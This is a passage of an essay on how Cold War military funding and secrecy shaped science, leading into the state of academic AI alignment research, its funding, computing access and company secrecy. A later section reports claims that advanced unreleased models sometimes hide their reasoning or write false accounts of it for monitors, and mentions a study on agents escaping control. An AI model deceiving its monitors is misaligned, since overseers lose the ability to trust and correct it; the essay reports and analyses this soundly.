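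Each station had six seismometers, three for fast vibrations and three for slow ones, and an accurate clock. The equipment added a pulse of known strength at the beginning and end of every record, so researchers could work out how the instrument had responded and compare records from different continents. A center in Washington copied the records onto film and distributed them, so university researchers no longer had to write to dozens of observatories and hope for a reply. The records are still in use, and the US Geological Survey published scans of some of the films in 2025.

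The military purpose influenced the design. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* explains that engineers adjusted the instruments to detect surface waves from very small events, which helped distinguish earthquakes from explosions. The same records also let seismologists locate three to five times as many earthquakes as before, and more precisely. On a map, the earthquakes formed narrow, nearly continuous belts, which turned out to be the edges of the Earth's plates.

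The network also provided a direct test of the idea that the sea floor spreads. Mid-ocean ridges are broken into segments that do not line up. In the older view, the rock on either side of a break had slid until the segments moved apart. If new sea floor spreads outward from each segment, the rock between them has to slide in the opposite direction. Earthquake records reveal which way a fault slipped, and the network's records showed the direction that spreading required. Before the network, about 20 percent of the data used to calculate slip direction was inconsistent. With its records, the share fell below 1 percent. The Navy still restricted detailed depths of the sea floor while another part of the Pentagon paid to distribute some of the best evidence for plate tectonics.

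### When the money fell

The Pentagon began cutting Vela's spending on seismology in 1964, as the program met many of its goals, and after 1967 it stopped paying for the network, which nearly closed. The National Science Foundation kept the foreign stations going with a few hundred thousand dollars a year, but by the mid-1970s three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a maintenance visit. The National Research Council's *Responsibilities and Requirements of a Growing Science* (1969), written by a committee of seismologists, warned that the country might waste the expertise it had just paid for.

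ARPA's budget for seismic research then fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, before recovering to $18 million in 1982. Universities probably suffered less than these totals suggest. According to the National Research Council, their share stayed at around $6 million a year until 1983, so most of the cuts must have fallen on detection arrays and other contractors. But inflation roughly halved the value of that $6 million over the 1970s.

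Seismologists could also turn to other funders, because the public had its own reasons to care about earthquakes. A huge earthquake struck Alaska in 1964, and one in San Fernando, California, killed 64 people in 1971. Many universities shifted their research from bombs to earthquakes. In fiscal year 1971 other agencies, mainly the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the National Science Foundation and the Geological Survey, spent $14.6 million on earthquake research.

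### What stayed secret, and why so much did not

The Air Force ran its own detection network in secret. The United States began monitoring foreign nuclear tests in 1947 under a classified program, and the Air Force Technical Applications Center later reported its estimates of Soviet yields to the government. The official formula for converting magnitude into yield used classified constants. Some research, including the 1971 results from Nevada, became public only several years later.

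The open network involved some deception too. Its organizers presented it to host countries as a project in basic seismology and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose. Foreign scientists could have guessed this purpose, since Eisenhower had publicly announced Vela's expansion in 1960 and Bates listed instruments for worldwide research among Vela's parts. The Soviet bloc, China and France did not take part.

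Still, the program was far more open than the NSA's work on codes, probably because openness helped it succeed. A treaty needs evidence that other governments will accept, and they had little reason to trust an accusation based on secret records. The Geneva talks had shown how easily each side could dismiss the other's instruments, even when it could see the data. Published methods might also deter cheating, because a government is less likely to risk a secret test if it knows others can detect one.

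The instruments were useful for basic science whatever the Pentagon intended. A seismometer records earthquakes as well as bombs, and researchers had to study large numbers of earthquakes to learn to tell the two apart. Foreign institutions contributed perhaps $6.5 million toward the network, while Vela contributed about $9 million, and they probably would not have done so without getting useful data in return. Vela's managers also needed ideas from a field with few experts, so they invited proposals from outside organizations, including foreign ones.

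Secrecy would not have hidden much in any case, because waves from a large explosion travel through the whole Earth. When the Soviet Union carried out its first underground nuclear test in October 1961, six of the new stations recorded it, as did a station in Sweden. Openness had a drawback, since a country planning a secret test could read the same papers. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, published its theory of how to muffle a bomb by exploding it in a cavity.

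### Contradicting the government on Soviet tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Between 1981 and 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviets of "likely" violations. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces these accusations to a poor correction for geology. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a bomb there produces smaller waves at distant stations than the same bomb in Kazakhstan.

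Formulas that seismologists have since published show how much this matters:

- Nevada: M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Kazakhstan: M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.08. Under the Nevada formula, that magnitude would imply a yield of about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. In 1977 the Air Force center's scientific panel agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested. With half the correction, the same test would still look like 265 kilotons. The government's own formula was secret, so these figures illustrate the problem and don't reproduce the official estimates.

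University seismologists could challenge the accusations because they had their own records. In the Columbia University interview *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, Sykes recalled taking part in at least five congressional hearings and meeting resistance, particularly from people at ARPA, by then called DARPA. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. Administration witnesses called the study flawed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee asked them for technical evidence, received none, and criticized them in the published hearing record.

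Officials also complained that seismologists had no data from inside the Soviet Union, but in 1987 the White House rejected a proposal for 12 American stations there. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental organization, had already agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1986 to put three temporary stations around the Kazakhstan test site. IRIS, a consortium of American universities, followed in 1988. The Soviets had given the US government the yields of several tests, but it also refused to release those. Soviet scientists then published the yields of many other tests. Researchers could check four of these against readings from Norway, and the seismic estimates for those four were accurate to within about 30 percent.

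Van der Vink worked for IRIS and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, so neither was neutral. But the Air Force's own panel had admitted that a correction was needed, and the congressional study supported their main point. In 1990 the Bush administration stopped accusing the Soviets of likely violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. By then the public dispute had lasted most of a decade. Seismologists' evidence that the accusations were weak had not been enough to make officials who opposed a wider test ban withdraw them.

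Military funding did not prevent this criticism. Paul Richards of Lamont faulted the official estimates of 1959 in a paper that also acknowledged more than two decades of support from ARPA and the Air Force. Others may have kept quiet to protect their grants, and they would be much harder for a historian to find.

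## What statistical studies find about defense research and secrecy

A historian can show that the Navy turned down a proposal to look for giant squid, but not how oceanography would have developed under another funder. Economists have tried to estimate a program's effects by comparing industries, places, inventions or people it affected strongly with similar ones it affected less. Most of these studies measure company spending or patents, so they provide only indirect evidence about university science.

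### Does defense money attract private research?

When a government pays a company to do research, the company may cut its own research budget or hire scientists away from other projects. In both cases, public money displaces private research. But a government contract can also pay for laboratories and skills that the company then uses for its own projects.

To find out which effect is larger, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used data on industries in mostly rich OECD countries and on individual French companies. A simple comparison would mislead, because governments may favor industries already growing. The economists therefore relied on defense budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's commercial prospects.

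Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in government research funding raised companies' own research spending by roughly 5 percent. They estimated this using predicted changes in defense research funding. For example, if aerospace companies usually receive 40 percent of a country's defense research money and that money rises by $1 billion after a terrorist attack, aerospace can expect another $400 million, however promising its research looks.

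One weakness is that defense research budgets often rise with orders for weapons, so a company may do more research because it expects those orders, not because of the research contract. Total spending also doesn't show what the companies studied or how much of that work they could publish.

### The lasting effects of wartime contracts

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which moved so many physicists into war work, spent more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, almost twice the share at the peak of the Cold War. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected all 2,254 of the agency's contracts and identified 3,137 patented inventions from its programs.

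They grouped patents by county and technology, so that electronics patents from Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT, formed one group. For each group, they calculated the share of 1940s patents that came from OSRD money. They then compared how groups with high and low shares grew from 1930 to 1970. Before 1940, high-share and low-share groups had grown at about the same rate, which makes it more plausible that the wartime money caused later differences.

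Doubling the wartime share was associated with 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. Both figures may be slightly too high, because Gross and Sampat appear to read the coefficients in a logarithmic equation as percentages. With coefficients of 0.2 and 0.3, a doubling would correspond to about 15 and 23 percent more patents (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 and 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). Either way, the effect is large for a program that ended soon after the war.

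Middlesex County was the most extreme case. Its patents in computing and communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell back to the prewar level, and by 1965 had risen to more than ten times that level.

Most of the later growth came from organizations other than OSRD's contractors and from patents that did not cite its inventions, as new companies started up and others moved in. The effect was similar in places with much and little government-funded invention after the war, and about twice as large in places with a leading university. But it appeared only in counties that were already in the top 5 percent for patents in the 1930s, so the program strengthened existing centers of invention rather than creating new ones.

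The main weakness is that some of this growth may have been relocation. If an engineer moves from Ohio to Massachusetts, patenting rises in Massachusetts without rising nationally. Patenting declined after the war in places with little OSRD money, so some relocation probably occurred.

To check the national effect, Gross and Sampat compared American patents with British and French ones. In the technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily, patents rose over 50 percent more in the United States after the war. Engineers moving within the country cannot explain this difference. But the American military kept funding electronics during the Cold War, so the wartime contracts may not account for all of it.

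American invention also shifted toward electronics and communications, as Forman would have expected. But patents cover devices and processes, so they cannot show whether basic physics shifted the same way.

### What happened to secret patents

In July 1940, Congress gave the Patent Office power to order inventors to keep their applications secret. During World War II the office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. Inventors who received an order could not get a patent, disclose the invention without permission, or appeal. On November 30, 1945, the government lifted nearly all the orders, and fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year. The office used a later version of this power against Davida in 1978.

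In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this episode to test whether secrecy stopped people from building on an invention. He found 8,475 of the affected applications in government archives and counted how often later patents cited them. Patent examiners added most of these citations, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related, but not that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

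Officials chose important inventions for secrecy, and later patents would probably have cited these often anyway, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would hide some of the harm from secrecy. To avoid this problem, Gross used the date on which the secrecy orders ended. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 only for months. For each application year, he compared the secret patents with others in the same technology that officials had considered for secrecy but left open, then checked whether the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

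The middle column below covers all secret applications. The last covers only applicants without an OSRD contract.

| Year of application | Extra wait for a patent | Difference in the chance of ever being cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | 6.5 points lower |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | 3.9 points lower |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | 1.7 points lower |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | 2.1 points higher |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | 0.4 points higher |
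| 1945 | 0.2 years | 6.4 points higher |

Between 1940 and 1945 the difference shifted by 12.9 percentage points. Later patents cited 86 percent of the inventions in this group, so the shift equals about 15 percent of that rate. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a shift of about 4 to 22 points.

Two further checks support the idea that secrecy was the cause. Secrecy did not affect how often inventors cited their own earlier patents, which they already knew about. The pattern also did not appear among patents that officials had considered making secret but left open.

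Secrecy had no detectable effect on OSRD's contractors either. Contractors could ask for permission to share an invention, especially with military suppliers, so the people most likely to build on it may already have known about it. If so, secrecy did the most harm to outsiders who had no one with clearance to talk to.

Secrecy harmed later invention mostly by delaying it. Long secrecy made a patent less likely to be cited by inventions filed three or four years after it, but the effect faded for inventions filed later than that. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of inventions. He also found no clear effect on whether a patent received many citations, so the most influential inventions may have recovered completely.

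The effect on the inventors themselves lasted longer. Among companies without OSRD contracts, some had all their wartime applications in a field made secret, and others had almost none. In the five years after the war, the first group was about 40 percentage points less likely to patent anything in that field, after allowing for prewar records. In the late 1950s the gap was still about 26 points. Some companies may have kept inventing and just stopped applying for patents. But small companies reacted most, and Gross thinks this points to a real cut in research, because large companies would have found it easier to rely on trade secrets.

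Secrecy also limited the spread of technical knowledge, as the government wanted. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books only from 1945 onward. Du Pont's catalogs for 1944 and 1946 listed almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, but about a tenth of the new terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy. By 1949, the two groups of terms did not differ significantly.

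Most of these orders lasted five years or less, while some Cold War secrets lasted for decades, and longer secrecy might have effects beyond delay. The citation records also begin only in 1947, so they miss the earliest inventions that built on each patent. Gross also could not work out the effect on the whole country, because the technologies with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war.

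### Money and secrecy can pull in opposite directions

Wartime research could both speed up invention and slow it down, because funding mainly affects how many results a field produces, while secrecy affects how many people can use each result.

Suppose a field produces 100 results a year, and half of them (50) lead someone else to a further result. A government program raises the number of results to 130. If all of them are open, 65 lead to something further. If secrecy makes each one 15 percent less likely to, about 55 do. The field still gains from the program, but less than it would have gained from the same money without secrecy. The percentages resemble those in the two patent studies, but the studies measured different things, so this is an illustration and not an estimate.

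The same wartime agency, OSRD, provides evidence on both effects. It funded a great deal of secret work on radar and electronics, and the government released most of the patents soon after the war. The growth that Gross and Sampat measured came mainly in the 1950s and 1960s, when engineers could read about the inventions, sell them and found companies to improve them. Their study therefore shows what heavy funding can do when secrecy is short. A program that kept its results secret for 30 years might not have the same effect.

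### Two separated communities of mathematicians

For most of the Soviet period, the authorities controlled which mathematicians could write to foreigners, travel or publish abroad. Most of their work was not classified, but these controls limited contact much as classification would have. The controls ended suddenly around 1990, so economists could see how far Soviet and foreign mathematics had diverged.

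Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used mathematics publication records going back about 70 years. Overall, Soviet mathematicians published about one paper for every three by Americans. They published 1.4 papers for every American one in integral equations, where the unknown function appears inside an integral, but only 0.06 for every American one in statistics.

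Chance explains much of this. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted some of the best young mathematicians for decades, and its subjects flourished there. John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard did the same for parts of topology in the United States. Money and politics mattered too. Soviet universities had less equipment for computer science, and one American who knew Soviet mathematicians thought statistics was a dangerous field there because it involved sensitive data. Without regular contact, neither side had much reason to take up the other's subjects.

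After 1990, the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Even citations to papers from before the Soviet collapse rose 40 percent above their earlier trend. Translations of many Soviet journals had been available since 1949, but Americans evidently hadn't read them closely. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked every American who might know how to solve it. A visitor from the Soviet Union told him that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems.

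This suggests that publishing old secrets may not be enough for others to use them. Researchers also need someone who can tell them which papers matter.

About 1,050 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Between 1992 and 2008, each published on average 20 more papers than a typical American colleague. Borjas and Doran compared Americans in fields where the Soviets were strong with Americans in fields the Soviets had neglected. The first group became less productive, wrote fewer outstanding papers, and more often moved to weaker institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the loss, so total output in the United States hardly changed.

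The study measures competition for jobs and attention at least as much as the value of open exchange, so it does not show that the Soviet ideas were worth little. Universities had a limited number of posts and journals a limited number of pages, and unemployment among new mathematics PhDs reached 12 percent in 1991. A newcomer who got a job often took it from someone else. Counting papers and citations also gives little idea of how much a new method helped the people who learned it.

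The same competition may reduce the loss to a field when researchers leave. If a mathematician leaves a university for the NSA, someone else can take the post, so the number of university mathematicians may not fall. The field loses the difference between what the two would have contributed, which may be small or very large.

Borjas and Doran also cite work by the economist Fabian Waldinger on scientists who left Germany in the Nazi era. Their doctoral students became less productive after they left, but their former colleagues did not. A secret program that hires leading professors might therefore harm their students more than their colleagues. The comparison understates the loss of published research, though, because the scientists who left Germany could still publish, and people in classified jobs mostly cannot.

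### What the statistics cannot see

People whose secret work kept them from publishing are either missing from these data or indistinguishable from people who stopped publishing for other reasons. Borjas and Doran counted someone as an American mathematician only after at least one published paper, so a student who joined the NSA straight after a doctorate, without publishing, would never appear. A professor who published and then joined would look the same as one who had lost interest in mathematics.

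The patent records have similar gaps. About a quarter of the secret applications that Gross found had not become patents by 1979, because their owners had abandoned them or the government still kept them secret. Two applications on codes became patents only in 2000. Gross also left out the Manhattan Project, because the government did not lift the secrecy orders on its applications with the others in 1945.

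Questions that researchers never asked are even harder to count. A patent or paper exists only if someone did the work, so a database has no record of an expedition that a biologist never proposed because the Navy owned the ship. Data on company spending have the same limitation, since an extra $1 million for radar is recorded the same way whether or not it displaced an idea for something else.

Comparing countries partly solves this problem. Soviet papers on integral equations show what able people studied under other influences, so they hint at how much the United States was missing in a way that American papers alone cannot. This works only if at least one of the countries lets its researchers publish, and neither allowed it for research on codes during most of the Cold War.

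## Academic alignment research before any state project

University alignment researchers already face milder versions of the problems that Cold War secrecy caused, though companies, not the government, are responsible. Companies hire many of the best young AI researchers. They also own the strongest AI models and decide who may study them. A state AI project could make these problems worse.

### How many people do alignment research?

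A common estimate is that about 600 researchers worked full-time in 2025 on technical AI safety, which includes alignment and some related work, such as making models harder to misuse. According to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, the estimate comes from a list of 68 organizations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, and the number of researchers is growing by 21 percent a year. At that rate, there would be about 730 in 2026. Roughly 500 more people worked on AI policy in 2025.

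The list misses many people, especially at universities. A professor in an ordinary computer science department who spends one day a week on alignment would not appear on it, and 100 such professors would add the equivalent of 20 full-time researchers. The careers organization 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working on major AI risks at "several thousand", including those at universities and large AI companies. That figure is probably too high for alignment alone, because it also covers work on other AI risks.

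Neither number measures how many alignment researchers work at universities, but grants allow a rough estimate. The Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025, gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year with overheads, that pays for 270 years of work, or 135 people for two years. Some of these researchers work outside universities, but university groups also have other funders. A plausible guess is therefore a few hundred full-time researchers at universities worldwide, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

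The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has over 100 technical staff, only some of whom work on alignment. If the list of 600 includes most of these staff, about 500 people remain, mainly at companies and at nonprofits such as METR, which assesses the risks of AI models. Company researchers are the hardest to count because alignment is also part of how companies build their products, so it is unclear whether to include, for example, an engineer who trains a model to follow instructions.

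### Who pays for the university research?

University alignment researchers can apply to governments, charities and AI companies for funding, whereas American physicists in the early 1950s relied almost entirely on military and nuclear agencies. The largest charitable funder is Open Philanthropy, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

The Alignment Project combines all three kinds of money. Its backers include British, Canadian and Australian government bodies, several charities, and the companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. The fund can also give researchers free computing power, and the technology news site DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud credits would be available.

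OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, or a fifth of the total, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said in a UK government press release that "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". But a team that hopes for another grant has a reason to soften its criticism of OpenAI's models. The institute also offers grant holders help from its own alignment researchers to shape their projects. This help may well improve the research, but it also gives the institute some influence over it, as the Navy had over oceanography.

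Funding is not very secure. In February 2026 Capacity expected a second round of grants later that year, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's website, a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, although other academic grants should follow. Competition is also strong: the institute received over 300 applications from universities, businesses and nonprofits for an earlier program on the safety of AI in society, and funded 20 projects.

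General science grants have become harder for American researchers to get. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that in fiscal year 2025 the National Science Foundation spent about as much as before but made about 20 percent fewer new grants. The share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent. These figures cover every field the foundation supports, so alignment researchers may have done better or worse than average.

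### What each kind of work needs

Theorists need the fewest resources. A theorist might try to prove that a person could catch a much more capable AI system's mistakes by having two such systems argue against each other. Like Diffie and Hellman, a theorist can make progress on this problem with paper and a computer.

Other researchers test how models behave by sending them thousands of questions or requests and checking the answers for deception, flattery or dangerous advice. They don't need a copy of the model, because companies sell access to their public models over the internet. But they see only what goes in and what comes out, and the company can change or withdraw the model during a study.

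Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. They need its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. With the weights, they can record the model's internal calculations as it reads a sentence, change one, and see whether the answer changes. Companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so academics mostly use open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compared the internals of 23 open-weight models, the largest with 235 billion weights.

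Each weight usually takes up two bytes of memory, so that model needs 470 gigabytes. A common AI chip holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes six chips. In a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for renting computers. Rounding the weights to half a byte each shrinks the model to about 118 gigabytes, which fits on two chips, but makes it slightly less accurate. Many universities can therefore do interpretability research, though a large model can take up all of a group's chips.

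Studies of training range from cheap to prohibitively expensive, depending on the size of the model. Changing the behavior of a small open-weight model takes hours on a few chips. One study, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), cost about $18,000, including the AI agents that did most of the research. But nobody at a university can train a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) and observe when an unwanted goal first appears. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none that came from universities alone.

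The gap in computing between large AI companies and academic laboratories is also widening, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Allen and Taufer report that the computing used to train notable models doubles roughly every five months. At that rate it grows about 28-fold in two years, and no university budget grows that fast. Shared public computers help a little. An American pilot program supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a center to run a permanent version.

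More computing does not guarantee better research. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that papers whose authors had more computing received more citations. But well-funded groups may attract strong researchers and publicity anyway, and a later study of language research is titled *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). A shortage of chips probably limits which questions academics can study more than how well they study them.

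### The drain to companies

Companies began hiring AI professors in large numbers well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Yann LeCun cut back his academic work at New York University to direct AI research at Facebook, and Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google Cloud. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) reports a major shift of AI talent to the top technology firms between 2005 and 2020, based on data on 150,000 computer scientists.

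Pay is an obvious reason. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to American census data and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The top 1 percent of scientists who published from companies earned $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Researchers who left universities for good then published 65 percent fewer papers a year on average and took out far more patents. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was offering some experienced researchers pay in the seven or eight figures.

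Young researchers with a strong record are the most likely to move to companies. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a 2025 analysis of nearly seven million papers. The analysis found that academics about five years into their careers with some of the most cited work were 100 times more likely to move to a company the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The ratio is so large partly because few of the veterans move. For example, if 1 in 5,000 veterans moved each year, 1 in 50 of the younger group would.

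These young researchers would otherwise have supervised students for another 30 years. Their departure may hurt students most, as Waldinger found for scientists who left Nazi Germany. But AI students today have more ways to learn, including from published code and company researchers, so the effect may be smaller.

The latest figures on new doctorates are more encouraging for universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on AI, shows where new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada found work:

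| Year | Companies | Universities | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2018 | 162 | 73 | 68% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

The number of new doctorates grew from 2010 to 2022, and nearly all of the increase went to companies. Universities hired about as many in 2022 as in 2010. The pattern then reversed, with universities hiring 66 more new doctorates in 2024 than in 2022 and companies only 8 more. Only nine of the 2024 graduates in these figures joined a government.

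Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a brain drain, and it does show that universities can still attract new researchers. But the table counts only first jobs, so someone who joins a company after five years at a university still counts as an academic. The most cited researchers are most likely to leave at that stage of their careers. Professors Fortune interviewed at four American universities disagreed about how serious the problem was.

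These figures all cover AI in general, and alignment could be different. A professor who joins Anthropic's alignment team leaves open university research but may do more alignment research than before, with better models. Companies also publish some of their alignment work, and Anthropic released the code and data for its $18,000 study. Such moves don't necessarily set back alignment research, but they leave fewer researchers who can choose their own questions and criticize a company without working for it.

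Academic and company AI researchers have limited contact. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that the two groups wrote AI papers together much less often than they would have if authors had picked partners at random, and that the number of joint papers grew only about as fast as the field. Some of this separation is ordinary, since people tend to write with colleagues who work nearby. The separation is far milder than the one between Soviet and American mathematicians, because both groups can read each other's published papers and attend the same conferences.

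### What companies already keep secret

In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article relies on more than two dozen sources, mostly unnamed, but there is also public evidence of what such models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

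The sources also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Alignment researchers especially want to understand this behavior. Academics can look for it in public models, but if it gets worse as models improve, they're studying a weaker form of the problem than the companies see. People at both companies are also debating whether to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally. That could keep dangerous abilities away from the public, though an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It would also leave outside researchers even further behind.

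Companies have also become more secretive about the models they do release. United Nations University reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as training code, the number of parameters (weights) and the size of the training data for several of their largest models. Without those details, outsiders struggle to work out why one model behaves better than another.

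A few outsiders get much more access, under certain conditions. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, and its work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

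In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on clearly defined tasks. But Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they can't judge it for themselves.

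University seismologists could check official claims about Soviet nuclear tests against their own records, but a company's training runs leave no public record to check. If METR and Anthropic disagreed about the redacted evidence, an academic could not tell who was right.

Even so, reviewers with limited access have made substantive criticisms. In May 2026, METR found that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey (METR, 2026). In November, after reading a private version of the next report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

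Companies do not always remove so much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR says that the report points out every redaction important to its conclusions. The conditions of access vary between studies, and the companies have a large say in them.

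### Open-weight models as a substitute

Most academics can only use public models. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best public ones, and further behind companies' unreleased models. Open-weight models still have a big advantage for research, because nobody can withdraw them. A student can download one, change it, publish the result and let a critic in another country repeat the experiment on the same model.

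Even some research inside companies depends on open-weight models. All the projects in Anthropic's fellowship program use them. The UK AI Security Institute is better placed than most outsiders because its staff have priority access to top models. Academics who win its grants can get credits to use models over the internet, but not the weights themselves.

Open-weight models are good enough only if what researchers learn from them also holds for stronger models. Anthropic has tested this directly, with mixed results.

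The $18,000 study examined how a weak supervisor can train a stronger AI model, as people may one day have to do. A small model acted as the teacher and a larger one as the student. The student scored 0 if it did no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it could have with perfect teaching. If the teacher gets 60 percent of answers right and the student could reach 80 percent, the gap is 20 points. A student that reaches 75 percent has closed 15 of them and scores 0.75.

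Two human researchers spent a week improving known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on programming (0.47). All of these experiments used open-weight models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters.

Anthropic then tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models. The Decoder reported an improvement of only 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic noted that it had tried only one method and scored the results in a simple way. It also found that the AI systems doing the research tended to exploit peculiarities of the models they were given. A human researcher with access to only one or two models could make the same mistake.

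A second study gave better results. In August 2026 Anthropic had Claude look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehavior in small models, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But one of the small models had only about 2 billion parameters, so a model 4.7 times larger would have roughly 10 billion, far fewer than the largest open-weight models. The study therefore shows that fixes can still work after a modest increase in size, but the gap between a university's model and a company's best is much larger.

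The same study included a test on a much stronger model, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, tried to fix it and could run experiments on it. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. An academic could not have repeated this test, because Anthropic does not share unfinished models.

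Claude's methods also beat those of 28 human safety researchers in the study. Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison was unfair to the humans, who had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas. Still, if AI agents can do a growing share of alignment research, a university that loses researchers could pay for agents to do some of their work, though it would then depend even more on companies for access to good agents.

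Researchers cannot simply measure small models and extend the trend to large ones either. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared how often attacks got models of different sizes to misbehave, and found no general link between size and safety. Larger models were safer in Google's Gemma family but less safe in four other families, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

Training seems to affect a model's behavior more than size does. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models that started out the same but received different safety training, and found that their behavior often differed more than that of models from different companies. This makes it harder to predict how a secret model will behave from an open one of about the same size, since the companies' training methods are secret too.

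A university team can make its findings more reliable by testing them on several families of models, trained in different ways, before it publishes. That would catch many methods that work only because of one model's quirks. But a method for aligning frontier models eventually has to be tested on one, ideally while the model is still in training, and academics need a company's help to do that.

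## Would a state AI project drain or reshape alignment research?

Academics need a company's help to study the best AI models. If the government took charge of those models, they would need the government's help instead, and possibly a security clearance. In December 2026, the United States had no publicly known state AI project, but officials were already testing companies' unreleased models, partly in secret, and some politicians wanted the government to go much further.

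### The forms a project could take

The best-known proposal is modeled on the atomic bomb program. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. The commission wanted the government to offer multiyear contracts to AI and data center companies, so company employees would have done much of the work. Congress has not set up such a program. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) again covers AI as one of many areas of competition with China.

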